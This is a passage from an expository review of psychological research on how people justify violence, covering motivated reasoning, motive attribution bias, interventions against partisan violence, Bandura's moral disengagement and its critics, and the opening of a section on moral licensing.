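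A reader who can't dispute the facts of an atrocity can still judge it by a different moral principle. Killing a prisoner looks very bad when judged by harm and fairness, but less bad when judged by loyalty to comrades and obedience to orders. Bernhard Leidner and Emanuele Castano call this shift between principles "morality shifting". In *Morality Shifting in the Context of Intergroup Violence* (2012), they had Americans read about atrocities committed by American soldiers or by soldiers from another country, then measured how readily ideas connected with different principles came to mind. When the culprits were American, harm and fairness came to mind less readily, and loyalty and authority more readily.

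Part of this may not be excuse-making, since a story about one's own army naturally brings loyalty to mind, as a story about one's own family would. It is harder to find an innocent reason for thoughts of harm to fade, because the victim suffers as much whoever shot him. However, the experiments measured which ideas came to mind soon after reading, and a person can think of loyalty and still want the soldier in prison.

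Morality shifting would also weaken Singer's argument that consistency leads people to count everyone's interests. Someone who praises his own soldiers for loyalty and condemns the enemy's for cruelty may be applying each principle correctly. To catch the inconsistency, he would have to ask why he picked a different principle for each army, and people seldom notice that they have made that choice.

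### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

If reasoning supplies the justification, people who reason well might be best at justifying whatever they want. The legal scholar Dan Kahan (2017) and his colleagues tested this with arithmetic. They asked about 1,100 Americans whether a skin cream made a rash better or worse, and gave them these figures:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
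| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to do harm, since 75 per cent of the people who used it improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't. But the largest number is 223, which at first glance makes the cream seem to work, and most participants got this kind of problem wrong. Others saw the same numbers presented as figures on whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also reversed the column headings for some people, so that the correct answer sometimes favoured the ban and sometimes counted against it.

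On the skin cream question, people who were better with numbers did better whatever their politics. On the gun question, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their party. Among people who were poor with numbers, partisans were about 25 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their party. Among the most numerate, the gap was about 45 points.

Kahan's explanation fits Kunda's third step. A numerate person gets a quick answer from a glance at the table and works out the percentages only if he dislikes that answer, in which case he finds that it was wrong. A less numerate person who dislikes the quick answer is less able to check it. Kahan thinks the underlying motive is belonging, because an opinion on gun control marks a person as a member of a group whose respect he needs. It would therefore be sensible, from the person's own point of view, to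 share his friends' opinion on gun control even when it is wrong.

Later studies have mostly not supported the claim about skill. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people reasoned in favour of their own side, but not that numerate people did so more. In emails published as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their sample was smaller than his and varied less in numeracy and politics, so it was misleading to say that they had failed to replicate his result. Researchers who had designed a form for planning replications make a similar case in *Key Insight* (2017), a post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. The objection is reasonable, because Kahan's effect is a difference between two differences, which takes many more people to detect than a simple difference does.

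But the objection has weakened as more studies have failed to find the effect. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four further teams that did not find effects of this sort, including Persson and colleagues in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). It also cites a 2023 study that took account of the complaints about earlier replications and still found no such effect.

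Numerate people probably favour their own side about as much as everyone else does, which suggests that training in statistics would not remove the bias. We also have no good evidence that the men with doctorates at Wannsee were better at deceiving themselves because of their education.

Wanting to be accurate may help more than being clever. Kunda reviews experiments in which people expected to have to justify their judgements to others. In a simulated murder trial, these people gave less undue weight to the evidence they heard first, but only if they were told before hearing it that they would have to justify their judgements. Knowing this beforehand apparently changed how they took in the evidence. If someone has already read the first reports of the Kunduz strike, it may be too late for him to benefit from learning that he'll have to defend his view of it. Accuracy goals can also backfire,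 as when people who expect to explain themselves work irrelevant details into their judgements.

### Why the other side attacks

Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) asked 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why each side in their conflict acted as it did. Participants thought their own side acted more out of love for its own members than out of hatred for the other side, and they thought the reverse about their opponents. Israelis who showed this pattern more strongly were more inclined to see the conflict with the Palestinians as impossible to resolve.

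Each side says that it acts from love and its enemy from hatred, so they can't both be right. But either may be right about a particular attack, since one side's motives may really be worse than the other's. The researchers use "bias" to mean a tendency in how people respond, not a mistake.

People may judge the other side's motives more harshly than their own side's for innocent reasons. They know their own side's families, fears and arguments, while they mostly know the other side through its attacks. Fear also seems to matter. In the two studies reported in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, people who felt more threatened by the other group rated its motives as worse but did not rate their own group's as any better. If they had mainly wanted to flatter their own side, we might have expected them to rate its motives more highly too. But when Waytz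 and his colleagues offered Democrats and Republicans money for accurate judgements of the other party, the bias weakened. Ignorance alone can't explain that, because the money gave them no new information.

*A fundamental cognitive bias increases support for violence against civilians* reports studies with 2,462 people during the war in Gaza and Israel that began in October 2023. It describes a "hate-motive bias", the tendency to overestimate how far hatred drives the other side's aggression and underestimate how far self-defence does. People with more of this bias supported several forms of violence against civilians more strongly. The association remained after the researchers accounted for people's ideology, how threatened they felt, and how far they dehumanised the other group.

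This evidence is among the most relevant in the subject, since few psychologists have measured attitudes to killing civilians during a war. But it is still a correlation. A person may support bombing a city because he thinks its people hate him, or he may decide that they hate him to justify bombing he already supports. The word "overestimate" is also hard to justify. A researcher can compare what one side believes about the other with what the other says about itself, but Waytz's results suggest that people describe their own side's motives too kindly, so the truth could lie anywhere between the two accounts.

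Beliefs about defence matter because most people think self-defence is right. The University of Gdańsk's *A global study reveals why people support intergroup violence* describes a survey of 18,128 people in 58 countries. In 56 of the countries, people were more willing to support extreme action to defend their group than to conquer others. Self-defence was also the only reason for violence that most people in both groups of young Colombians accepted. People who are persuaded that the enemy is about to attack can therefore support an attack without giving up their principles.

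### How valid reasoning can lead to a first strike

A toy calculation shows how this works. Suppose a leader has to decide whether to attack a neighbouring group or wait. Let *p* be the chance that the neighbours will attack if he waits, *L* the number of his own people who would then die, and *C* the number who would die if he struck first. Assume that a first strike would end the threat. If he cares only about losing as few of his own people as possible, he should strike when

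*p* × *L* > *C*

Say that *L* is 100 and *C* is 40. If *p* is 0.3, he can expect to lose 30 people by waiting, which is fewer than 40, so he waits. If *p* is 0.8, he can expect to lose 80, so he strikes, as he would for any *p* above 0.4.

| What the leader believes | *p* | Expected deaths if he waits | Deaths if he strikes | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The neighbours probably won't attack | 0.3 | 30 | 40 | Wait |
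| The neighbours are full of hatred | 0.8 | 80 | 40 | Strike |
| They probably won't attack, but may be afraid of him | 0.44 | 44 | 40 | Strike |
| They are likely to attack, but only from fear, and a truce would calm them | 0.2 after a truce | 20 | 40 | Wait |

If a leader's true chance of winning is 0.3 but he believes it is 0.8, he will start a war that he would not have started had he known the facts. His reasoning from the false number is valid, so neither checking his logic nor improving his skill at calculation would prevent the war, and greater skill would bring him to the same decision sooner.

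The result in the third row doesn't require hatred on either side. The leader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the neighbours want to attack him. If they don't, he thinks there is still a 20 per cent chance that they will attack out of fear, because they may be making the same calculation about him. This raises his estimate of the chance of an attack from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is past the tipping point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how two people who would both prefer peace can each have good reason to shoot first.

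The fourth row shows why a mistake about motives can be deadly even when the estimate of danger is correct. Suppose fear makes the neighbours 80 per cent likely to attack, and offering a truce might cut the risk to 20 per cent. A leader who believes they act from hatred won't make the offer, because he thinks it would change nothing.

The calculation also leaves out the neighbours who would die. If the strike would kill 60 of them and the leader valued their lives as much as his own people's, the cost of striking would rise to 100. The expected loss from waiting can't exceed 100, because *p* can't exceed 1, so he would never strike. In this example, then, a false belief about the enemy leads to violence only if the leader also favours his own people. Real leaders rarely know *p*, and motivated reasoning can affect *C* as well, since people who want a war tend to expect a short one.

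Accurate beliefs don't guarantee peace. If the neighbours are 80 per cent likely to attack and no truce would stop them, a leader who knows this and reasons soundly will still attack, unless he gives weight to their deaths.

### How many people support political violence

Most tests of whether correcting such beliefs works have studied Americans' attitudes to the opposing party. The first difficulty is measuring how many Americans support political violence. Some surveys have put the share as high as 44 per cent. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2021) argue in *American Support for Political Violence is Low* that these figures are 30 to 900 per cent too high, depending on the question.

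Researchers typically ask people how far it is justified for their party to use violence to advance its political goals, offer five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal", and count every answer except "not at all" as support. Someone who isn't paying attention and clicks at random will therefore appear to support violence four times out of five. In one of Westwood and colleagues' experiments, 31 per cent of people failed a simple test on what they had just read. If they all answered at random and nobody supported violence, the survey would still show about 25 per cent support (0.31 × 0.8).

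The word "violence" is also vague, and people may take it to mean anything from a scuffle at a protest to murder. So the researchers described particular crimes to 3,041 people, such as a Democratic driver hitting a group of Republicans who are registering voters in Florida. People overwhelmingly rejected assault and murder, and nearly everyone wanted the culprit charged, including those who said they supported the crime. They were no more tolerant of political crimes than of other crimes, which suggests that the few who approve of political violence mostly approve of violence in general.

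This fits the crime figures. The researchers counted 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019, compared with about 1.2 million violent crimes of all kinds. But low public support doesn't protect politicians from the few people willing to kill. In 2025 gunmen murdered the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and the conservative activist Charlie Kirk within three months of each other.

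### Correcting beliefs about the other side

In *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans' Support for Partisan Violence* (2022), Joseph Mernyk and colleagues suggested that people may support violence partly because they expect it from the other side. In four studies with 4,741 Americans, Democrats and Republicans both exaggerated their opponents' support for violence, by between 245 and 442 per cent. When the researchers told some participants the true figures, support for violence fell by 34 per cent in one study, and willingness to take part in it fell by 44 per cent in another. Some of the reduction remained a month later.

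The toy calculation predicts this, since lowering *p* should make people less inclined to strike. By contrast, in the American study, telling people how few terrorist attacks Muslims had committed did not reduce collective blame. It may matter that the figure about attacks concerned the past, while Mernyk and colleagues told people how much they had to fear.

Carelessness may explain part of the exaggeration, though. When hardly anyone supports something, a person who puts a survey slider in the middle of the scale will greatly overestimate support without having thought about his opponents at all. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, followed 9,810 Americans over time and found that their beliefs about the other party fluctuated widely. Beliefs this unstable are unlikely to cause much hostility,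 and the researchers estimated that for many people the fluctuations would outweigh the effect of a correction within a month. They also examined 67 statistical tests from earlier studies and judged the evidence that corrections work to be weak. In their own experiments with 2,846 people, changing beliefs about opponents had no consistent effect on support for violence.

Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, also found that a correction had no effect if people also received information that cast doubt on it or heard a conflicting story. Kunda's account would lead us to expect this, because a correction alone leaves people without a respectable reason to keep believing the worst of the other party, and a conflicting story gives them one. Outside the laboratory, people are likely to hear such stories on most days, sometimes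 from politicians who gain by frightening them.

The largest comparison of remedies found small benefits. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and dozens of other researchers, published in 2024) tested the treatments, chosen from 252 proposals, on 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three treatments reduced dislike of the other party, but only five reduced support for partisan violence. The table ranks some of the treatments by estimated effect, with 1 the most effective of the 25. Neighbouring ranks may differ only by chance.

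| What participants did | Rank for reducing support for violence | Rank for reducing dislike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watched Democrats and Republicans learn that the other side was less extreme than they had thought | 1 | 5 |
| Watched both candidates for governor of Utah promise to accept the election result | 2 | 21 |
| Guessed how many opponents supported undemocratic acts, then saw the true figure | 3 | 7 |
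| Read that a leader and over 90 per cent of their own party reject violence | 4 | 19 |
| Read a message from an opponent who was willing to learn about their views | 5 | 9 |
| Watched British people with opposed politics become friendly | 7 | 1 |
| Read that peaceful protest works better than violent protest | 18 | 24 |
| Watched scenes of democracies collapsing | 25 | 13 |

Two of the top three treatments corrected beliefs about opponents, so Mernyk and colleagues were probably right that such corrections can work. But even the best treatment lowered average support by only 2.8 points, from 10.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. That is a drop of about a quarter, and a *d* of about 0.14. An experiment with fewer than 3,000 people could easily miss an effect of that size, which may be why Dias and colleagues found no consistent effect. Voelkel and colleagues did not expect a single online exercise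 to have large or lasting effects, and say they wanted to find out which kinds of message work better.

Reducing people's dislike of their opponents is apparently a different task from reducing their support for violence against them. The video of friendly British people reduced dislike the most, but wasn't among the five treatments that reduced support for violence. The two treatments in which politicians rejected violence or accepted defeat did little to reduce dislike, but were among the best at reducing support for violence. An article making the purely practical argument that violence doesn't achieve its goals had little effect on either.

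## Excusing harm before and after the act: moral disengagement and rationalisation

The article arguing that violence doesn't achieve its goals may have had little effect because its readers had already made up their minds. Jonathan Haidt thinks that most moral judgement works this way, with the verdict coming first and the reasons later. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he calls his account the social intuitionist model. It goes roughly like this:

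1. Someone sees or hears about an act.
2. He has an immediate intuition that it is right or wrong.
3. He makes a judgement that matches the intuition.
4. If he has to explain himself, he looks for reasons that support the judgement.
5. His reasons may give other people new intuitions, and theirs may do the same to him.

Haidt compares people to lawyers defending a client rather than judges looking for the truth. He thinks people can reason their way to a judgement alone, but rarely do. If he is right, the man in the bar decides that the stranger deserves a punch as soon as he sees the smile, and thinking it over alone will mostly strengthen his case against the stranger. A friend could still change his mind by giving him a different intuition.

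Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews that he, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy held with about 30 American students. One story they asked about involved a brother and sister who sleep together once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said this was wrong. Some mentioned inbreeding, and the interviewer reminded them of the contraception. Others mentioned emotional harm, and he reminded them that there was none. Many gave up their reasons one by one but kept the judgement, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

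Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) re-examined the story and found that many people didn't believe it. They thought siblings who did this would probably suffer for it, whatever the interviewer said. Others thought incest was wrong regardless of its consequences, which is also a reason. Once the researchers set both groups aside, hardly any dumbfounding was left. Cillian McHugh and his colleagues replied that people often endorse such a reason when a questionnaire offers it, but seldom mention it unprompted or apply it consistently to other cases.

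The story is a poor guide to violence because everyone can say what is wrong with breaking a man's jaw. People who argue about a punch usually disagree about whether the victim deserved it, and they seldom run out of reasons for their view.

Another of the model's predictions has little experimental support. If intuitions drive judgement, people who smell something disgusting should judge a wrong more harshly, even when the smell is unrelated to it. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) pooled the experiments on this and found a very small effect (*d* = 0.11), which disappeared when they corrected for publication bias.

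The philosopher Jeanette Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine (2009) accept that most moral judgements are quick, but deny that this makes reasoning useless. Someone who concluded years ago that only cowards hit people may now feel disgust at the sight of a raised fist, an intuition that came from reasoning. People can also notice a hostile first reaction and overrule it, if they want to and have enough time and attention. The Chicago police training supports this, since officers who had practised looking for alternative explanations later found more of them without taking longer.

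The psychologist Fiery Cushman goes further and defends rationalisation itself. In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), he points out that instinct, habit and custom guide much of what people do and may contain useful information that nobody has put into words. Suppose a man leaves a bar without knowing why. If he asks himself what would have made leaving sensible, he may conclude that the bar was dangerous and avoid it next week. His explanation is a rationalisation, since that belief did not make him leave, but it may well be true, and he can now use it in his reasoning.

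This works only if the original impulse was sound. A man who has just punched a stranger can ask himself the same question and conclude that the stranger was a threat and that such men only understand force, and he will then take that belief into his next quarrel.

### How people get round their own standards

Haidt is mainly concerned with how people reach a verdict. Albert Bandura wanted to explain how people who already think an act is wrong manage to do it. Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, describe how people normally restrain themselves, roughly as follows:

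1. A child acquires standards from what adults teach him, how they react to his behaviour, and how they judge their own.
2. Later, when he is about to act, he notices what he is doing and compares it with those standards.
3. If the act would break them, he expects to feel guilt and contempt for himself.
4. He holds back to avoid those feelings.

On this account, a standard restrains someone only if he expects to blame himself for breaking it. Bandura (2002), in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, contrasts this self-blame with "dispassionate abstract reasoning", which he thinks does not govern moral conduct. If he is right, it is not surprising that teaching young offenders to argue better about moral dilemmas has not clearly reduced reoffending.

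Someone can therefore escape self-blame while keeping his standards. Bandura lists eight methods of doing this, each of which changes how a person sees the act, his own part in it, its effects, or the victim. In 1957, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza had already described five similar "techniques of neutralisation" among young delinquents. The table shows the nearest match for each of Bandura's methods.

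| Bandura's device | A violent example | Nearest technique in Sykes and Matza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral justification | A man beats up his sister's boyfriend to defend the family's honour | Appeal to higher loyalties |
| Euphemistic labelling | Interrogators call half-drowning a prisoner "enhanced interrogation" | Denial of injury |
| Advantageous comparison | A man who has stabbed a rival in the leg says others would have shot him | No close match |
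| Displacement of responsibility | A guard who beats a prisoner says his sergeant told him to | Denial of responsibility |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Each member of a firing squad thinks the others' bullets killed the prisoner | Denial of responsibility, in part |
| Distorting the consequences | A father who hits his son says children soon get over it | Denial of injury |
| Dehumanisation | A policeman thinks of the people he is clubbing as animals | Denial of the victim, in part |
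| Attribution of blame | A husband says his wife made him hit her | Denial of the victim |

Sykes and Matza also include condemning the condemners, which Bandura leaves out. A boy does this when he answers a charge of assault by saying the police are violent themselves.

Sykes and Matza argued against the view that delinquents have a moral code opposed to everyone else's. They pointed out that many delinquents feel guilty, admire honest people, and are careful about whom they steal from or attack. They concluded that delinquents mostly share ordinary values, and so need a way to excuse breaking them. In *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?*, Ribeaud and Eisner (2010) found enough overlap among the three concepts to combine them in a single scale of what they call moral neutralisation.

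Bandura and colleagues think redescribing the act is the most effective of these strategies, because it can replace self-blame with self-approval. A guard who blames his sergeant feels less guilty, but a man who sees his violence as defending his family's honour may be proud of himself.

### When somebody else supplies the excuse

Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson (1975) tested two of the devices in an experiment. Male students, working in threes, had to punish another team's bad decisions with electric shocks, choosing a strength from 1 to 10. No one received any shocks. Over an intercom, some students overheard an assistant describe the other team as perceptive and understanding, and others heard him call them an animalistic, rotten bunch. Some believed that they alone set the shock for one member of the other team, and others that the whole team would get the average of the three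 students' choices.

The students gave stronger shocks when they had heard the recipients called animals, and when they shared responsibility for the shocks. According to Bandura and colleagues, they justified punishing the "animals" on moral grounds but condemned punishing the others. The assistant's remark insulted the team as well as denying their humanity, so the students may simply have disliked them. Researchers have since disputed how much dehumanisation itself contributes to violence.

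Other experiments suggest that euphemism and distance from the victim also make people more willing to harm someone. Edward Diener and his colleagues (1975) found that people assaulted someone much more aggressively when the experimenters used a harmless name for the assault. Stanley Milgram found that about two-thirds of people obeyed an order to give a man apparently dangerous shocks when he was in another room, compared with 40 per cent when he was in the same room and 30 per cent when they had to force his hand onto the shock plate. Having the victim close by makes it harder to play down what one is doing to him.

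In all these experiments, the researchers provided the excuse, or made it easier, before the harm began. They chose at random who got it, so the results are good evidence that an excuse can increase harm. But a student who hears an official call people animals didn't think of the excuse himself. The results therefore apply more to soldiers and prison guards, whose superiors provide the words and take the responsibility, than to the man in the bar, who has to make up his own excuse in a second or two.

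Executions are a real example of an institution that supplies excuses. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo (2005) gave a questionnaire to 246 staff at maximum-security prisons in the American South. Members of the execution teams gave the most moral and economic justifications for the death penalty, were the most likely to deny personal responsibility, and dehumanised the condemned the most. Staff who comforted the prisoners and their families rejected such views most strongly, and guards who took no part in executions came in between. Bandura's theory predicts this pattern, but prisons don't choose execution teams at random. Someone who already thinks murderers deserve to die is more likely to agree to join one, so the team members may have held these views before they took part in executions.

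Alfred McAlister, Bandura and Steven Owen were in the middle of a national survey about military force when the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 happened, so they could compare Americans interviewed before the attacks with others interviewed afterwards. Those interviewed afterwards agreed more with statements that the researchers count as moral disengagement, and supported military action more strongly. In their statistical model, the rise in disengagement accounted for all of the rise in support for immediate strikes on suspected terrorist bases, and for part of the rise in support for bombing Iraq.

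The timing makes it fairly clear that the attacks changed people's opinions, but it doesn't show that people supported force because they had first justified it to themselves. Both answers came from the same interview, so people who were angry and wanted a strike may have agreed with any statement that favoured one.

### How strongly excuses go with aggression

Most later research uses the scale that Bandura and colleagues developed with 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 near Rome. The pupils said how far they agreed with 32 statements, four for each device. The statements include that slapping and shoving someone is just a way of joking, and that some people deserve to be treated like animals.

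Pupils who agreed more with the scale's statements were more aggressive, both by their own account and by other people's. Among the youngest, the correlation between the scale and aggression was 0.52 when pupils rated themselves, 0.46 when classmates named the children who fought and insulted others, 0.38 when mothers did the rating, and 0.22 when teachers did. Among the older pupils, it was 0.36 for self-ratings and 0.29 for both classmates' and mothers' reports.

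Aggression correlated most strongly with the three kinds of excuse that redescribe the act (0.34 combined) and the two that concern the victim (0.33 combined). It correlated much more weakly with avoiding responsibility (0.16) and playing down the harm (0.15). Bandura and colleagues conclude that people find it easy to hurt others when they think of it as "doing worthy things with unworthy people".

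Many researchers have since found similar correlations. Concha-Salgado, Ramírez and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Disengagement as a Self-Regulatory Cognitive Process of Transgressions*, list the main meta-analyses:

| What researchers compared with moral disengagement | Studies pooled | *r* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggression | 41 papers | 0.35 |
| Aggression at ages 8 to 18 | 27 studies | 0.27 |
| Crime | 20 articles | 0.35 |
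| Bullying at ages 7 to 19 | 47 samples | 0.31 |
| Being a victim of bullying | the same 47 samples | 0.08 |
| Defending victims of bullying | the same 47 samples | −0.11 |

Excuses and aggression have a correlation of 0.35, which means they share about 12 per cent of their variation. This correlation is larger than most effects psychologists find in this area, and larger than the link between moral reasoning and reoffending (0.20). Gini, Thornberg and colleagues (2021) report in *Longitudinal Links of Individual and Collective Morality with Adolescents' Peer Aggression* that the link between excuses and aggression is almost twice as strong for adolescents as for children.

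Different kinds of violence seem to go with different excuses. In *Mediating Role of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms*, Navas-Martínez, Contreras and Cano-Lozano (2025) surveyed 2,124 Spanish adolescents about violence against their parents, other young people and their partners. Those who attacked their parents tended to blame them and to compare the violence with worse behaviour. Those who attacked other young people tended to see the violence as morally justified and to play down its effects. Those who attacked other young people or their partners also tended to use euphemisms for violence. Adolescents who felt that their parents criticised and rejected them were more likely to commit all three kinds of violence and to accept excuses for it, so an unhappy home may contribute to both the violence and the excuses.

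### Do the excuses come before the harm?

A correlation between making excuses and hitting people doesn't show which causes the other. Bandura's theory requires at least some excuses to come first, because they remove the expectation of guilt that would otherwise stop a boy from hitting someone. Sykes and Matza accepted that delinquents justify themselves afterwards, but thought the justifications often came first and made the offence possible. If Haidt is right, we would expect most of them to come afterwards.

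Following the same people over time can help show whether excuses come before aggression or after it. Gini and colleagues surveyed 1,158 Italian adolescents in the autumn and again in the spring. Those who had accepted more excuses in the autumn were more aggressive when provoked in the spring, even after allowing for their earlier aggression. Sjögren, Thornberg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of moral disengagement as predictors of direct and indirect bullying perpetration*, followed 471 Swedish pupils for about three months and found that those who saw harmful acts as serving a good purpose later bullied others more. Caprara, Tisak and colleagues, in *The contribution of moral disengagement in mediating individual tendencies toward aggression*, followed 345 people from about 17 to 25 and concluded that disengagement helps irritable people who brood on grievances to act on them. *Moral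 Emotions, Moral Disengagement and Aggressive Behavior* reports a study that surveyed 245 young adolescents four times and found that excuses predicted later aggression and aggression also predicted later excuses.

These studies share a weakness, because they mostly compare pupils with one another. Suppose Ben accepts more excuses than Sam every term and also gets into more fights every term. Ben's excuses in the autumn will then predict that he fights more than Sam in the spring, even if his excuses and his fighting both come from growing up with a violent father and neither affects the other. A better method compares Ben with himself, testing whether he fights more than usual in the spring if he accepts more excuses than usual in the autumn.

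The evidence that excuses come first mostly disappears when researchers compare pupils with themselves over time instead of with their classmates. *Bullying Perpetration, Moral Disengagement and Need for Popularity* makes both comparisons, using four surveys of 3,017 adolescents held six months apart. Pupils who accepted more excuses than their classmates bullied more than their classmates six months later. But pupils who accepted more excuses than usual did not bully more than usual at the next survey, and those who bullied more than usual did not go on to accept more excuses. A rise in how much a pupil wanted to be popular did predict a rise in both, though it explained only about 4 or 5 per cent of the changes. Pupils who start to care more about status may therefore begin to bully people and to excuse bullying at around the same time.

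Ribeaud and Eisner (2015), in *The Nature of the Association Between Moral Neutralization and Aggression*, surveyed 1,032 young people at about age 11 and again at nearly 14. Those who came to accept more excuses also became more aggressive, even after the researchers allowed for several other influences. But neither acceptance of excuses nor aggression at the first survey did much to predict the other at the second.

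The summary of *The Growth Trajectory of Moral Disengagement in Junior High School Students* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an aggressive temperament led to more excuses later, and not the other way round. The results section, however, reports that temperament did not predict later excuses, so it is hard to draw any conclusion from the study.

Surveys months or years apart could easily miss an excuse that works in seconds. The man in the bar may tell himself that the stranger deserves it, hit him, and have forgotten it by the next survey. So the within-person studies count against the idea that a growing habit of making excuses gradually makes someone violent, but not against the idea that an excuse makes a particular blow easier, which the shock experiments support.

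### Killing woodlice

A person who excuses one act of violence may find the next one easier, so the same excuse may come after one act and before another. *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)* (Jarrett, 2012) describes how Andy Martens and Spee Kosloff studied this by asking 50 students to kill woodlice. Each student sat alone with 21 live woodlice and an adapted coffee grinder, and had 12 seconds to drop in as many as they wished, one at a time, then another 12 seconds to do it again. A hidden block kept the woodlice safe. Half of the students knew that no woodlice would die, and the other half thought the killing was real.

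| What the students believed | Woodlice in the first round | Woodlice in the second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The killing was real | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| No woodlice would die | about 5.5 | about 5.5 |

Martens and Kosloff (2012), in *Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, tried to repeat an earlier finding that students who had to kill more bugs at first then chose to kill more, provided they thought the killing was real. Students who thought they were killing woodlice began more slowly than those who knew they weren't, then caught up but never put in more. Practice can't explain the difference, since both groups got the same amount. The students who thought they were killing seem to have lost some reluctance, but there is no sign that they developed a taste for killing.

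Martens and Kosloff suggest two reasons for this. People may want to justify the first killing, which they can't undo, and killing more suggests that there was nothing wrong with it. Or they may get used to killing, which requires no reasoning. In the earlier experiments, the effect appeared among people who saw some similarity between bugs and themselves. That fits the first explanation, because someone who sees a bug as a mere thing has nothing to justify. But it also fits the second, because people who feel some kinship with bugs have more discomfort to get used to. The researchers did not record what the students told themselves between the two rounds, so the experiments show that killing can become easier, but not that excuses make it easier.

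Harming woodlice is also very different from harming people. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* points out that the experiment does have one advantage over giving someone shocks, because death is permanent while the effects of a non-lethal shock wear off. If people justify themselves because they can't make amends, we would expect murderers to do so more than men who have been in fights. Nobody has tested this directly.

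### When a reason is not an excuse

The psychologists Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer object that much of what Bandura calls disengagement is sincere moral judgement. Bandura's scale includes the statement that it is all right to fight to protect your friends. Someone who agrees may believe that hurting people is wrong and that abandoning a friend is worse. That person is still applying moral standards, weighing one against another. Most of the young Colombian peacebuilders accepted violence in self-defence and would presumably have agreed with the statement about friends too.

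Their argument against the theory goes roughly like this:

1. If someone breaks a moral rule and doesn't blame himself, Bandura takes this as a sign of disengagement.
2. Moral rules conflict, so people sometimes have to break one in order to keep another.
3. People accept this even in made-up cases, such as the runaway trolley, where they have done nothing and their self-respect is not at stake.
4. So the absence of self-blame doesn't show that someone has switched off his standards (from 2 and 3).
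5. To call it disengagement, a researcher has to decide that the person's moral view is wrong, which psychology can't establish.

In their survey around 11 September, McAlister and his colleagues counted people as morally disengaged if they thought that military force is right when it prevents more suffering than it causes. Many philosophers think this, and Dahl and Waltzer doubt that anyone would need to protect their self-respect after saying that the Allies were right to land in France in 1944. They add that people who break one rule for the sake of another often remain troubled by it. Bandura gives Sergeant Alvin York, a pacifist who became an American hero of the First World War, as an example of moral justification, but York later criticised his country's part in the war.

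Bandura replied in the same journal in 2018 that theories based on moral reasoning are incomplete because they don't explain why people fail to act on their standards. He also wrote that people can use the standards themselves to support harmful causes. Both claims are plausible, but neither answers the objection. If someone who sincerely acts on a harmful principle counts as disengaged, the word covers both people who silence their consciences and people who obey them. The difference matters because reminding a violent man of his standards might stop him if he has been avoiding them, but could encourage him if he thinks they require the attack.

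The objection also makes the correlations weaker evidence. Someone who agrees that it is all right to beat a person who insults your family approves of a kind of violence, so it isn't surprising that he fights more. Other statements on the scale are harder to defend as principles, such as the claim that insults between children don't hurt anyone. If excuses work by removing guilt, people who accept more of them should feel much less of it, but in the Italian study the correlation between the scale and a measure of guilt and the wish to make amends was only −0.18 among the older pupils.

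One way to tell an excuse from a principle is to check whether people also apply it to others. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno (2008) let people choose whether they or the next participant would do a short, easy task, leaving the other with a long, dull one. Most took the easy task. They rated this choice as fairer than did people who watched someone else make it. But when they had to remember a string of digits while answering, they rated it no fairer than observers did.

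This result is awkward for Haidt's view, because the quick judgement was the fair one and the self-serving one seems to have taken some thought. The experiment was small, though, and participants risked at most about 45 minutes of boredom. Researchers could apply the same test to Bandura's scale by asking a boy who thinks it is all right to beat someone for insulting his family whether it would be all right for someone to beat him for insulting theirs. If he says no, he is probably making an excuse for himself.

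## Moral licensing: whether good deeds give permission to do harm

Someone who has recently behaved well may feel that he doesn't need an excuse for behaving badly. If this effect, called moral licensing, applied to violence, a man who talked two strangers out of a fight on Friday might be quicker to hit somebody on Saturday, and teaching people to behave better would undo some of its own benefit.

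### Credits and credentials

Suppose a police sergeant spends his Saturdays coaching at a boxing club where most of the boys are black. One night a black teenager swears at him during a search, and he hits the boy in the face. Afterwards he may think he shouldn't have done it, but that he has done a lot for boys like this one and can be forgiven a lapse. Psychologists would say he is drawing on moral credit, which offsets a bad act without making it look any better. Or he may think that a man who gives up his Saturdays for black boys obviously isn't racist, so he must have hit this one because the boy was dangerous. Here he is relying on moral credentials, which change how he sees the act.

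The two theories make different predictions, which Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues set out in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024):

| | Moral credit | Moral credentials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the good deed provides | Something to set against a bad act | Evidence of what sort of person he is |
| How he sees the later act | Wrong, but he can afford it | Not really wrong |
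| Whether both acts must be of the same kind | No | Yes |
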